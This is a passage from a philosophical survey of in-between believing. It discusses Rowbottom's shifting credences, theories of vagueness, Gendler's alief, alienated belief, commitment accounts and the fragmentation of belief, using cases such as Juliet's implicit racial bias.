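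Clara, by contrast, has heard two conflicting reports and has a steady credence of 0.5 that the bridge is closed. She won't necessarily take the other road half the time, because her choice also depends on the journey times. If the old road takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 60 when she has to turn back, it will take her 40 minutes on average (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60). If she wants the shorter expected journey, she will take the other road when it takes 35 minutes and risk the bridge when it takes 45, with the same credence in both cases. She will also say that she isn't sure, and neither outcome will surprise her much. A call to the council would probably resolve her uncertainty and make her other responses consistent with what she learned. Tom already has the information that the call would give him, but he isn't using it when he drives.

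### Rowbottom's shifting view

Darrell Rowbottom thinks credence can explain more than this suggests. In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (2007), he proposed that in-between believing might be a state in which a person's credence is very sensitive to context. On this view, someone like Geraldine may have a definite credence at each moment, but it changes when her son walks in.

Rowbottom also criticised the alternative. Schwitzgebel had spoken of the proportion of a profile that a person has, but if the list of dispositions never ends, it is unclear what a proportion of it would be. This is a fair objection to treating match as a quantity, including in the scores for Ana and Tom, but we can still say which responses Tom has and which he lacks. He further objected that every belief would seem to be an in-between one, since even when Konstantin lived across the hall, enough alcohol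 would have made his neighbour forget his name. Schwitzgebel can reply that drunkenness excuses forgetting the name, but twenty years of fading memory doesn't.

The later paper, Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* (2016), describes two mechanisms. Both use conditional credences, written D(p | b), which are how confident a person is in p assuming b is true. A person has many of these at once, but only the one whose b matches their current background information is active.

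One mechanism is a change of information. You may be confident that nobody is outside your office, and then hear a knock. Your credence that someone is there, given a knock, was high all along, and the knock makes it active. Rowbottom explains Kaipeng's trembling in the same way. Suppose that his conditional credences are these:

- D(death is bad | death is imminent) = 0.9
- D(death is bad | death is not imminent) = 0.1

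In the barracks, Kaipeng's lower credence that death is bad is active, and he sincerely says that death is not bad. On the battlefield he concludes that death is imminent, so the higher credence becomes active, and he trembles. Rowbottom accepts that this change would be irrational, and the nearness of death does seem to be no evidence that death is bad. But the view is about how credences do change, whether or not they should.

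The other mechanism is a change in the conditional credence itself, with no relevant change of information. Rowbottom uses Schwitzgebel's example of Antonio, who feels sure of God's existence at the birth of a child and finds the idea foolish when the church gossips visit. Perhaps his credence is high when he feels wonder, middling when calm and low when irritated. Rowbottom suggests that when we ask what Antonio believes, we usually want to know his credence when calm, much as we describe a friend with bipolar disorder by how the friend is most of the time. The mechanisms can also combine, since news can change our mood, which can affect how we take the news.

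Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the shifting view doesn't tell us Juliet's overall attitude, including what she believes about race and intelligence while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. She still has a view then, just as she would if she were asleep. The other objection is that Juliet undervalues the essay on racial equality while agreeing with it, and a single credence cannot be both high and low at once.

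Rowbottom replies that credences need not shift with every change of scene. Juliet may have one credence while mowing, washing up and sleeping, and a different one only when she meets or imagines someone who isn't white. Her credence while mowing may be hard to discover, perhaps because asking her would disturb it, but that doesn't show that she has none. Rowbottom also denies that we need an attitude that covers every situation. Saying what somebody believes always assumes a limited range of circumstances, since a brain injury or a good philosophy book could change what the person believes.

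This answers the question about the lawn, but a black student deciding whether to take Juliet's class wants to know how Juliet will respond in the classroom. The student can't learn that from Juliet's credence on the lawn. To help the student, Rowbottom would have to add Juliet's conditional credences for the classroom, the hiring committee and so on. That list would resemble the detailed description of Juliet's dispositions that Schwitzgebel recommends.

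Rowbottom offers two replies about the essay. People can be wrong about their own credences, so Juliet may think she agrees with the conclusion while her actual credence is low. Or her credence may be fluctuating too fast for anyone to notice, since nobody can observe a mind at a single instant. Both are possible, but either one lets the shifting view fit almost any mixture of responses. The view is easier to test if we assume a shift affects everything that depends on the credence. Juliet's willingness to bet on the equality of the races, or to rely on it in an argument, should then fall while she is undervaluing the essay. If it stays high, a drop in credence is a poor explanation of her marking.

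Rowbottom claims only that shifting is one reasonable explanation of such cases, and that it is most promising where a person's information or emotional state changes a great deal. The explanation fits Antonio well and Kaipeng's trembling on the battlefield fairly well. It fits Juliet less well, because her two sets of responses often occur together.

### Three theories of vagueness applied to Juliet

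In an imagined row of a thousand people, the first has every disposition typical of believing that the races are equally intelligent, the last has none, and each person differs from the next in only one small tendency. It seems absurd that one small tendency could make the difference between believing and not believing. But if it never does, then the last person believes in equality too, which is plainly false. This is a version of the sorites paradox, whose traditional example is a heap that loses one grain at a time. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular responses: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth. They have different implications for the sentence "Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent".

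Epistemicists hold that every application of a vague word is either true or false, even in borderline cases, where the truth may be unknowable (Watson, *Vagueness*). On this view, the row contains a last believer, and Juliet is on one side of the boundary or the other, but we cannot find out which. An epistemicist would therefore reject the fourth step of the vagueness argument, unless it means only that no one could find a line. This changes little in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, an owner who admits that a ferry is only borderline seaworthy thereby admits not knowing that it is fit to sail. Likewise, someone who accepts that Juliet is a borderline believer should not assert either that she believes or that she doesn't.

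Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making a word precise, called sharpenings. The course notes *Vagueness (Β)* give the example of "child", where each sharpening sets an exact age limit that includes everyone who is definitely a child and excludes everyone who definitely isn't. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Juliet would count as a believer on a sharpening of "believes" that emphasised argument, but not on one that emphasised everyday expectations, so "Juliet believes it" is neither true nor false. Yet "either Juliet believes it or she doesn't" is true, because it holds on every sharpening.

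Belief fits this theory less neatly than childhood does. Borderline children can all be ordered by age, but neither Ana nor Tom is clearly closer to believing that the bridge is closed. A supervaluationist would have to allow some sharpenings on which Ana believes it and Tom doesn't, and others on which the reverse is true.

On a degree theory, statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and "Juliet believes it" might be true to degree 0.5. This doesn't mean that Juliet is half confident, or that there is an even chance that she believes it. An observer could know everything about her and be certain that the statement is half true. Nicholas Smith has tried to connect degrees of truth with credence by treating a person's degree of belief in a statement as its expected degree of truth. If an observer thinks the statement about Juliet is equally likely to be true to degree 0.4 or 0.8,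 their degree of belief in it would be 0.6. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, argues that this account fails, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of vague language to provide a uniform theory of confidence. A single degree of truth also has the same weakness as the averages for Ana and Tom, since it would describe two very different people in the same way.

Talking about credence instead of belief wouldn't remove the vagueness either. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* proposes that the word "credence" is vague and applies supervaluationism to it. On this view, there may be no fact about whether Clara's credence is exactly 0.5 or slightly more.

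Schwitzgebel doesn't choose among these theories. He finds it convenient to give up the rule that every statement is either true or false, but he offers a translation for readers who want to keep it. They can count "Juliet believes it" as true only if she clearly believes it, which makes the sentence false, and count "Juliet in-between believes it" as true. This gives every sentence about Juliet a truth value, but it introduces a new boundary, between clearly believing and in-between believing. A colleague of hers might be egalitarian in every way except for being very slightly more surprised by an excellent essay when its author is black. It isn't obvious whether that colleague clearly believes in equality or is an in-between case.

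Philosophers use the term higher-order vagueness for cases where the borderline region itself has no clear boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which has no clear beginning. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and their view gets some support from the fact that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Those who think it is real reply that people avoid such phrases because they are confusing, not because they are meaningless. If they are right, adding categories such as "nearly believes" or "barely in-between" would only create more boundaries that nobody can draw.

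## Does sincere judgement or everyday conduct decide what someone believes?

Some rivals to Schwitzgebel's in-between verdict on Juliet give a definite answer. On the pro-judgment view, people whose words and conduct diverge believe what they sincerely judge, so Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent and doesn't believe otherwise. On the anti-judgment view, people believe what their conduct reflects, so Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, whatever she says. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, points out that each view needs another mental state to explain the behaviour that doesn't fit the belief. Something other than belief must distort Juliet's marking if she believes the races are equally intelligent, or keep her arguing that they are if she doesn't.

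Intellectualism implies the pro-judgment view of divided cases. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, cites two clear statements of it. Saul Kripke's principle is that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p" believes that p. L. Jonathan Cohen defines believing that p as being disposed to feel it true that p when attending to the matter, whether or not one is willing to act accordingly. Anyone who doubts that Juliet believes in equality will want a reason to accept such principles, and Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman have each offered one.

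### Two arguments for following the judgement

Gendler's argument is about evidence.

1. Beliefs respond to evidence.
2. Juliet's considered judgement about race and intelligence responds to evidence, but her habitual reactions do not.
3. So she believes what she judges, and her reactions come from something other than belief.

Juliet formed her judgement by reading the research, and she would presumably change it if the research turned out differently. But however much she reads, she is just as surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay.

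Zimmerman's argument is about praise and criticism. Suppose someone absent-mindedly carries some rubbish to the place where the bin used to be.

1. If this person believed that the bin was still there, we could fittingly call them ignorant or try to persuade them that it had moved.
2. Neither response is fitting.
3. So the person doesn't believe that the bin is still there.

Even if their premises are true, these arguments show only that the habitual response doesn't express a belief, not that the judgement does. Perhaps a belief has to both respond to evidence and guide everyday conduct. Then neither would qualify, because Juliet's judgement doesn't guide her everyday conduct and her reactions don't respond to evidence. To rule this out, a defender of the pro-judgement view has to add either that responding to evidence is enough for belief or that Juliet must have a definite belief one way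 or the other, and the in-between account denies both.

### Alief

Gendler attributes the contrary reactions to what she calls alief. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler 2008) describes it roughly as an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a particular way to an apparent stimulus. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) gives a fuller account, beginning with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors who walk to the middle must believe that the glass will hold, or they would stay off it. Yet some feel dizzy, and a reporter saw one woman clinging to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other.

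Gendler defines an alief as a mental state whose contents tend to become active together because the person associates them. A typical alief has three parts. The representational part registers an object or situation, though not necessarily in words or concepts. The affective part is an emotional experience. The behavioural part readies the person to make a movement, which makes the movement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Two of the examples below come from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues.

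| Situation | Belief | Representational part | Affective part | Behavioural part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the Skywalk | The glass will hold | A cliff edge | Fear | Getting ready to retreat |
| Looking at good fudge in the shape of dog faeces | It is fudge | Dog faeces | Disgust | Getting ready to refuse it |
| Using sugar from a bottle with a cyanide label | It is sugar | Cyanide | A sense of danger | Getting ready to avoid it |

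Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts activates the alief, and the person may not notice. An alief can also be a disposition. Most of us already have the fudge alief in this sense, because we would feel disgust if we saw the fudge. Gendler also allows for untypical aliefs with no obvious emotional part. In one possible example, Gendler left a wallet at home, borrowed cash from a friend, and then searched a bag for the wallet to put the cash in. This is much like Ben's driving toward the bridge.

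Gendler distinguishes alief from doubt. H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but walk under one without a qualm if they are about to miss a train. Gendler thinks the glass Skywalk is different, because a parent crossing it to save a child might be entirely certain that it was safe and still hesitate and shudder.

Alief is not a kind of imagining either. In a follow-up experiment, Rozin's team poured sugar from the same container into two bottles while participants watched. The participants then labelled one bottle as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were still reluctant to have a drink sweetened from the second bottle. Its label had prompted them to think that it contained no cyanide, so Gendler argues that the word "cyanide" must have triggered their reluctance by association, without their accepting, even in imagination, that the bottle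 contained any.

Some philosophers doubt that we need a new kind of mental state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Another worry is that an alief is just a thought, a feeling and an impulse that happen to occur together. Gendler replies that a state may take three words to describe without being made of three other states, and that belief and desire may themselves have developed from such simpler clusters. The pro-judgment view doesn't require alief to be a single state, since habit, association or emotion could produce Juliet's reactions instead. It would face a problem, though, if the best explanation of those reactions turned out to be another belief about race.

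The Skywalk is a good case for alief, and Schwitzgebel agrees that someone trembling on a glass floor still believes it will support them. But the trembling is a narrow exception that leads to few inferences. Juliet's bias includes judgements about how clever particular people are and conclusions about whom to hire. To treat it as alief, we have to suppose a cluster of associations can do much of what we normally expect a belief to do.

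### Evidence and habit

Habits sometimes change as soon as the evidence does. Schwitzgebel's example is that after parking in a new car park, he may leave the office and set off in the right direction without thinking about it. Juliet's reactions are more stubborn, but they might well soften if she met enough brilliant black students, and some studies of implicit bias report changes of this kind. Her judgement may also be less open to evidence than it seems, because it belongs to a political outlook she cares about. Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to revise that judgement if good evidence against it appeared.

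In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne considers four possible standards for how responsive a state has to be to count as a belief.

- **It responds to all evidence.** Bob, a baseball fielder, sees the ball in the air and runs to the right spot, but he couldn't say where it will land. What he sees guides his running but not his statements.
- **It responds systematically.** Sam, a teenager, would change what he says about the job market if his friends told him it had got harder, but not if his family told him the same thing.
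- **It responds immediately.** Thomas, who is learning set theory, reads a watertight proof that some infinities are larger than others, but accepts the conclusion only after going through it several times.
- **It responds to some evidence.** Judgements meet this standard, but so do many habits. Ben turns back when he sees a diversion sign, and a frightened visitor to the Skywalk might stop trembling after jumping on the glass and seeing it hold.

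So the first three standards exclude many sincere judgements, and the last admits many habits. Careful reflection doesn't always improve judgement. Marley-Payne cites an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which basketball experts predicted game results less accurately when they had to analyse their reasons first.

Gendler could reply that the evidence premise is about how beliefs ought to behave. Thomas's slowness would then be a failure to meet a standard that still applies to him. This reading is reasonable, since Gendler says that a norm of tracking the truth governs belief. But Gendler also says that something is amiss when people believe P and continue to alieve the opposite, whereas believing P and imagining the opposite breaks no rule. If people ought to bring their aliefs into line with what they have learned, such a norm can't by itself separate belief from alief. Gendler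 would have to show that the norm governs belief directly and alief only through its conflict with belief.

In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton defends the weaker requirement that a belief must be capable of rational revision in response to strong evidence against it. Helton argues that people are rationally required to revise their beliefs when they have such evidence, and that they can't be required to do what they are unable to do. Strong emotion or inattention might prevent a revision that someone is able to make, much as padding can stop a fragile glass from breaking. The weaker requirement makes the first premise of Gendler's argument easier to accept but the second harder, because Juliet's expectations also meet it if enough experience could correct them.

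Defenders of the pro-judgment view could still argue that judgements respond to evidence more than habits do. In a published commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Schwitzgebel allows that this may be defensible. But a difference of degree is a weak basis for saying that Juliet wholly has one belief and wholly lacks the other.

### Which praise and blame fit

Zimmerman is right that it would be odd to lecture Ben on the state of the bridge. But we can remind him of the email, and once he sees the barrier, he might well criticise himself for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open. Kaipeng's fellow Stoics could accuse him of wavering about death. We can praise Juliet for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her assumptions about her black students. Schwitzgebel concludes that only some of the responses appropriate to a believer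 fit these people, and only some of those appropriate to someone who believes the opposite.

This seems a more accurate account of how people would treat them, and it undermines Zimmerman's second premise. A defender might answer that we are really criticising Juliet for failing to control her habits. That is plausible for Ben, whose fault is inattention, but less so for Juliet, because we object partly to her being wrong about how clever her students are.

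### Alienated beliefs

David Hunter has defended an anti-judgment view of at least some divided cases. As Schwitzgebel reports it, Hunter's account says that to believe P is to be disposed to behave and respond in whatever ways would serve one's purposes if P were true. A person can have this disposition while judging that P is false or unjustified. Hunter calls such a belief alienated, by analogy with Harry Frankfurt's account of desire, on which a smoker can want a cigarette while repudiating that desire. On this view, Juliet would believe that black people are less intelligent but be alienated from that belief.

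Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would sooner attribute the racist belief to Juliet than the egalitarian one. She seldom reflects on race, but her students and colleagues deal with her expectations every day and mostly want to know about those.

One objection is that people don't talk about themselves in this way. Juliet would hardly say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that is false." The sentence resembles G. E. Moore's paradoxical example, "It's raining but I don't believe that it is." Moore's sentence sounds absurd, even though it could be true, because people often don't believe it is raining when it is. An onlooker can say without absurdity that it is raining and Moore doesn't believe it.

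The comparison therefore doesn't refute Hunter. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that people may be unable to make such a statement about themselves sensibly even when it is true, and that his own view can also sound unnatural. The oddity still gives some reason to doubt Hunter's definition. Saying "I believe P" normally commits the speaker to P, and the definition doesn't explain why it should if believing is a matter of everyday conduct. Hunter also has to distinguish judging from believing, because if Juliet *believed* that her racist belief was false, she would apparently believe both that black people are less intelligent and that they are not.

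Schwitzgebel also objects that rejecting a belief already weakens it. Someone who judges P false is not disposed to assert P or rely on it in careful reasoning, which are normally ways of treating P as true. He infers that alienated beliefs are always in-between cases. Hunter holds instead that a person can have a belief fully or only partly, whether or not they are alienated from it.

Schwitzgebel's inference seems too quick, since his own account doesn't require a believer to have the whole profile. The man who takes for granted that he is God's gift to women might sincerely reject that description and still believe it almost completely. Schwitzgebel's objection is stronger against Juliet's supposed racist belief. She argues against it, is shocked by openly racist remarks, and sometimes tries to correct her own reactions. Those are large gaps in the profile, and Hunter would need a reason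 to discount them.

### Marley-Payne's case against intellectualism

Intellectualists can also appeal to inference. Stephen Stich argued that a person's beliefs form a network in which almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce a conclusion. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Her mind uses the rule whenever she understands a sentence, but she can't state it, so she can't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The rule therefore doesn't seem to be among her beliefs. Neil Levy argues similarly that implicit biases are only "patchy endorsements", because they take part in too few inferences to be beliefs.

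Marley-Payne replies that many things we can say are also available to us for some tasks but not others. You may struggle to think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", although you could spell "deny" at once if asked. The most we can require is that a belief combine with enough others, and states we never put into words can meet that standard. In a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line, which kept Rafael Nadal on that side, and then two hard shots the other way. Nadal returned weakly, and Federer won the point with a sharply angled shot. The plan depended on what Federer knew about Nadal and on each return, but it unfolded too fast for conscious deliberation. Ben's mistaken idea of his route also affects his other plans, such as who should collect the dry cleaning.

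Marley-Payne concludes that any state is a belief if it is sophisticated enough and guides action in the right way. Sincere judgements still qualify, so this is not an anti-judgment view, and it implies that Juliet has both beliefs. A definition based only on non-verbal conduct would have trouble with some abstract opinions. One reader of the paper imagines two people who disagree about whether God directly causes every event but otherwise behave identically. Only what they say and think could show that their beliefs differ.

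In a commentary, Keith Frankish agrees with much of this but objects to sorting the states by whether they guide speech or other behaviour. Juliet's considered view might also guide her actions, such as campaigning for fairer grading rules, and her bias might also guide her speech, such as remarking that a student isn't very bright. Frankish suggests instead that a reflective belief guides behaviour by becoming a conscious thought, while a non-reflective belief guides it without becoming one.

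This distinction matters in practice because argument is more likely to change a reflective belief, and advising someone to think before acting helps only if the reflective belief is the better one. It would also make clearer what the pro-judgment view counts as belief. But Frankish, like Marley-Payne, sees no good reason to reserve the word "belief" for the reflective kind. Marley-Payne accepts the criticism but doubts that there are only two kinds, since conscious images, snap judgements and considered opinions can all conflict with one another.

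In another commentary, Schwitzgebel considers other defences of intellectualism. Many people find it natural to say that Juliet believes what she says. Intellectualism also fits how some philosophers use "belief" when they discuss knowledge and language, and it might encourage people to improve. Schwitzgebel finds some merit in each defence but thinks none is decisive, partly because intuitions about Juliet vary and philosophers who study action use the word differently. He thinks the choice should depend on what we most need the word "belief" for.

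### The pragmatic argument

Schwitzgebel develops this idea in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* with the case of Daniel, a graduate student who says passionately that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as the well-off. He tips generously on principle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tells someone clearing tables in a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. If he saw a labourer in an extra-legroom seat on a plane and an engineer squeezed into a middle seat, he might briefly feel that something was wrong.

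Schwitzgebel starts from the claim that the facts about Daniel don't force us to classify him one way. If several classifications fit well enough, we can choose between them according to our purposes and values. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so he thinks it should name the most important thing it could plausibly name. In his view, that is how people generally act, reason and feel. We can use "judgement" for what they endorse on reflection.

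Schwitzgebel gives three reasons for this choice. It reflects the greater value we should place on how people live, it keeps philosophers from focusing too narrowly on the intellect, and it discourages "noxiously comfortable" opinions of ourselves. If Daniel's beliefs are whatever he endorses, he can find out what he believes about the working poor by asking himself whether they deserve respect, and he will like the answer. If his beliefs also depend on his conduct, he has to consider how he speaks to waiters and whom he steps aside for.

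It is uncertain whether the choice of word would have this effect. Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have suggested that people may be more willing to change if we say, "Of course you believe in equality, but look at these reactions." Schwitzgebel grants that this is an open empirical question and that an intellectualist could examine their conduct separately, but he doubts that people would do so as reliably. Marley-Payne replies that we should also consider the people harmed by bias, who may find it easier to organise against it if they can call it discriminatory belief.

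People's behaviour can also be more sensible than what they say. Nancy sincerely says that her underachieving son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, but her behaviour is more realistic. Telling her that she doesn't fully believe it might help her stay cautious. Schwitzgebel welcomes this, but it means that the pragmatic argument isn't always a reason for people to live up to what they say.

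### Avowal as a commitment

Richard Moran, and Victoria McGeer with Philip Pettit, have emphasised that to avow a belief is to declare it as one's own, which commits the speaker to some self-regulation in the future. Other people can hold the speaker to this commitment, which the charge of self-flattery tends to obscure.

Colin, one of Tumulty's examples, has agreed with his partner Frances to share the housework and childcare equally, and he often says how glad he is that they do. But he is slow to notice unpleasant jobs, and he is least willing to do those that people associate with women and that nobody will see him do. When Colin says he believes in sharing the work equally, he is taking a position rather than summarising evidence about his habits, and Frances can use that position to insist that he do the laundry. He could not defend himself by saying that she had overestimated how strongly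 he was disposed to do it.

If belief is this kind of commitment, the pro-judgment view needn't make anyone comfortable. If we say that Colin believes in equal sharing, we imply that he fails by his own standard when he doesn't share equally. Telling him that he doesn't fully believe it might even excuse him, since his conduct would then partly match his beliefs. The commitment account also explains why "I believe P, but P is false" sounds wrong, because the speaker makes a commitment and withdraws it in the same sentence.

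Schwitzgebel agrees that avowals commit people but draws the opposite conclusion. Colin has to live up to his avowal to make it true, so the avowal can't be enough by itself. Tumulty suggests that attributing an attitude to someone can help to shape that attitude, which fits Schwitzgebel's view well. If telling Colin that he believes in equal sharing helps him become a more reliable partner, he still had something to achieve after his avowal.

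The commitment account answers the complaint that the pro-judgment view must flatter people, but it doesn't show that commitment is sufficient for belief. People can commit themselves to paying a debt and never pay it. The account also works better for values and ideals than for the case of Ben and the bridge, since Ben isn't failing to live up to a principle. It also explains little about animal belief. Marley-Payne points out that we readily say a dog knows it is time for a walk, although the dog has avowed nothing.

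### How far the dispute is about a word

The pro-judgment view is right only if considered judgements differ in kind from spontaneous reactions and whatever makes them different is enough for belief. No evidence so far has established such a difference. Appealing to commitment is more promising, but its defenders still have to explain why people who make a commitment and rarely keep it should count as full believers. The anti-judgment view is right only if Juliet's arguments, and the decisions she bases on them, count for little in how she treats the world. Schwitzgebel's own view requires that both sets of responses matter and that Juliet has no good excuse for either gap.

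Much of this disagreement could remain even if everyone agreed about how Juliet judges and behaves. Gendler would say that she believes in equality and has contrary aliefs, while Schwitzgebel would say that she judges the races equal but only partly believes it. Both could expect the same behaviour from her on the first day of term. Schwitzgebel accepts that his dispute with the pro-judgment view is partly terminological, though he thinks the choice of terms matters.

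The dispute is about facts as well as words. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) observes that the rival accounts all assume that some psychological structure explains the mismatch. Whether Juliet's reactions come from associations or from stored information about groups of people is a factual question, and the answer affects what would change them. Philosophers also disagree about whether we are free to choose what "belief" means. Helton compares beliefs to calcium atoms and Joshua trees, which exist whether or not anyone recognises them. On that view, a definition's usefulness is no evidence that it is correct.

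Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, proposes that the right attribution depends on context, and objects to forcing every case into a single analysis. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that we use belief attributions both to report what a person would say and to predict and explain what the person does. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, "yes" is the helpful answer, because "it's complicated" would suggest that he doubts the principle. If two cleaners who know him say that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect, they are also telling each other something useful about his behaviour.

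Jenson (2015) draws the more radical conclusion that belief is a strong candidate for elimination, because what people report differs from what their non-verbal behaviour indicates. If different ways of detecting something give very different results, Jenson argues, we have reason to doubt that it exists. This argument would be more persuasive if the methods disagreed about most beliefs. Someone who believes that a class starts at two o'clock will usually say so and also turn up on time, and we would lose a useful way of predicting both if we stopped talking about beliefs.

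## Contradictory beliefs and divided minds

On the pro-judgment and anti-judgment views, Juliet has a single belief about race and intelligence, and her remaining responses have some other explanation. On the contradictory-belief view, she believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Schwitzgebel attributes this view to Brie Gertler and "maybe" Fred Sommers, though neither wrote about Juliet.

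On Gertler's version, someone in Juliet's position believes both P and not-P. Juliet would still reject the sentence "the races are equally intelligent and they aren't". An observer who says "she believes P and she believes not-P" is only reporting a conflict among her beliefs. The observer would contradict himself only if he said that she believes P and doesn't believe P.

Sommers distinguishes taking the world to be a certain way from taking a proposition to be true. Kaipeng, for example, takes the proposition "death is not bad" to be true, but on the battlefield he seems to take the world to be one in which death is bad. An animal could presumably do the first without the second, since the first requires no sentence to accept or reject. The distinction helps explain how the conflict can last, because accepting a sentence may not change how the world strikes a person. But if these are two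 different attitudes, it is less clear that Kaipeng has two conflicting *beliefs*. Someone could reserve the word "belief" for one of them and return to the pro-judgment or anti-judgment view.

### Separate stores

If Juliet has both beliefs, we need to explain why she doesn't notice the conflict and give one up. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum answer that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments.

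1. Juliet acquires a mental representation that the races are equally intelligent, perhaps by reading the research, and stores it in one fragment.
2. She also acquires a representation that black people are less intelligent and stores it in a different fragment.
3. Nothing routinely compares the two fragments, so the contradiction survives.
4. Conscious planning and speech draw only on the egalitarian fragment, while quick reactions, such as crossing the street to avoid someone, draw on the racist one.
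5. Whichever representation is active combines with her desires and other beliefs to produce a response.

The standard example of a fragmented mind comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed an inconsistency in his own beliefs about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street was roughly parallel to a nearby railway, that the street ran roughly east–west, and that the railway ran roughly north–south. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis had never put the three together, and he had no bias to hide and nothing to gain from the mistake.

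Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, develop the theory by contrasting it with the "web of belief", on which all of a person's beliefs are connected, so changing one can affect any of the others. On their theory, contradictory beliefs prompt the mind to resolve the conflict when they are in the same fragment, but need not when they are in different ones. People normally update one fragment at a time. The same belief can also have copies in several fragments, so correcting one copy may leave the others unchanged.

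Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving it food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again, without any new training. Psychologists call this renewal, and it also occurs in humans. It can occur even after 160 trials without the expected outcome. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the second room changed only the fragment that was active there. They suggest that implicit biases return after apparently successful training for the same reason.

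Renewal shows that what an animal has learned can depend on where it is, but it is weaker evidence for separate stores. A single store could contain the information that the bell means food in the first room but not in the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to this description when they say that, on their theory, the association is a relation between the bell, the food and a context.

Fragmentation explains better than the shifting view how Juliet marks the essay on racial equality, because two fragments could guide different responses at the same time. The division between speech and quick reactions fits the rest of her story less well, since her bias also affects how she weighs up job applicants, which is slow and deliberate. A defender can add that hiring decisions also draw on the racist fragment, but should then specify in advance which activities draw on which fragment, or the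 theory will fit whatever Juliet does.

### Storage and access

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain some divided cases without contradictory beliefs. They think Ben has stored the information that the bridge is closed but fails to access it on his way to work. On their view, information is either stored or not, but access to it comes in degrees, as it does for Moore and Botterill in the case of Konstantin's fading name. The information from Ben's email guides what he tells his wife but not how he steers, and few things besides the sight of the bridge bring it to mind. Access can also take more or less effort, and the mental systems that have access may influence behaviour a lot or a little.

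This gives representationalists their own way to grade a belief attribution: they can say that a person has stored P and then describe how available it is. The description would look much like a dispositional profile, because we learn about access by seeing which responses a person gives in which conditions. The accounts differ over whether anything remains to discover once we have the description. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whether Ben has stored the information is a further question, and the answer would be different for someone who had never read the email than for someone who couldn't recall it.

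You probably believe that there are eight planets. Do you also believe that there are fewer than 127? Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises this kind of question as a problem for representationalism, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer it by testing what a person has stored. Drawing an inference takes longer than activating a stored representation, other things being equal. So if you have stored only the first belief, you should confirm "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets".

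They acknowledge that other things are often not equal. Recalling the password for a website you rarely visit may take longer than working out, for the first time, that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) adds that it would be hard to separate the time spent on inference from the time spent processing the words. Extra activity in brain areas associated with inference would be similarly hard to interpret, since those areas might be active for many other reasons.

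A better experiment would keep the question the same and vary what people learn. One group could read that a fridge contains eight bottles, and another that it contains six in the door and two on a shelf. Both groups would answer the question "Are there eight bottles in the fridge?" If the second group were slower, the wording of the question couldn't explain the delay. But the result would show only how each group arrived at the answer. It wouldn't show that the slower group didn't already believe there were eight bottles, unless we assumed that believing something requires having stored it.

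### Findings that dispositions may not explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite various psychological results that they think only representations can explain. In one, people asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Representationalists explain this by saying that the second group represents the task with two negations and has to translate each card into those terms.

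A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different beliefs about their task, because they are disposed to describe it differently and to work at different speeds. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reasonably ask where these dispositions come from, and a representation containing negations is a good answer. But the participants had just heard the instructions and could keep the words in mind as they sorted, so the result is weaker evidence about whether someone stores a sentence about racial equality for twenty years.

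They make a similar argument about inference. In one experiment, people saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that appeared too briefly for them to see consciously. They then responded faster to an 8, but a hidden 8 did not speed their responses to a 3. A simple association between the numbers should work in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that their minds were using the structure of the sentence. This is probably the best evidence for sentence-like representations among the findings cited. But this experiment, too, used a sentence that people had just read, and it is a large further step to conclude that all standing beliefs are stored this way.

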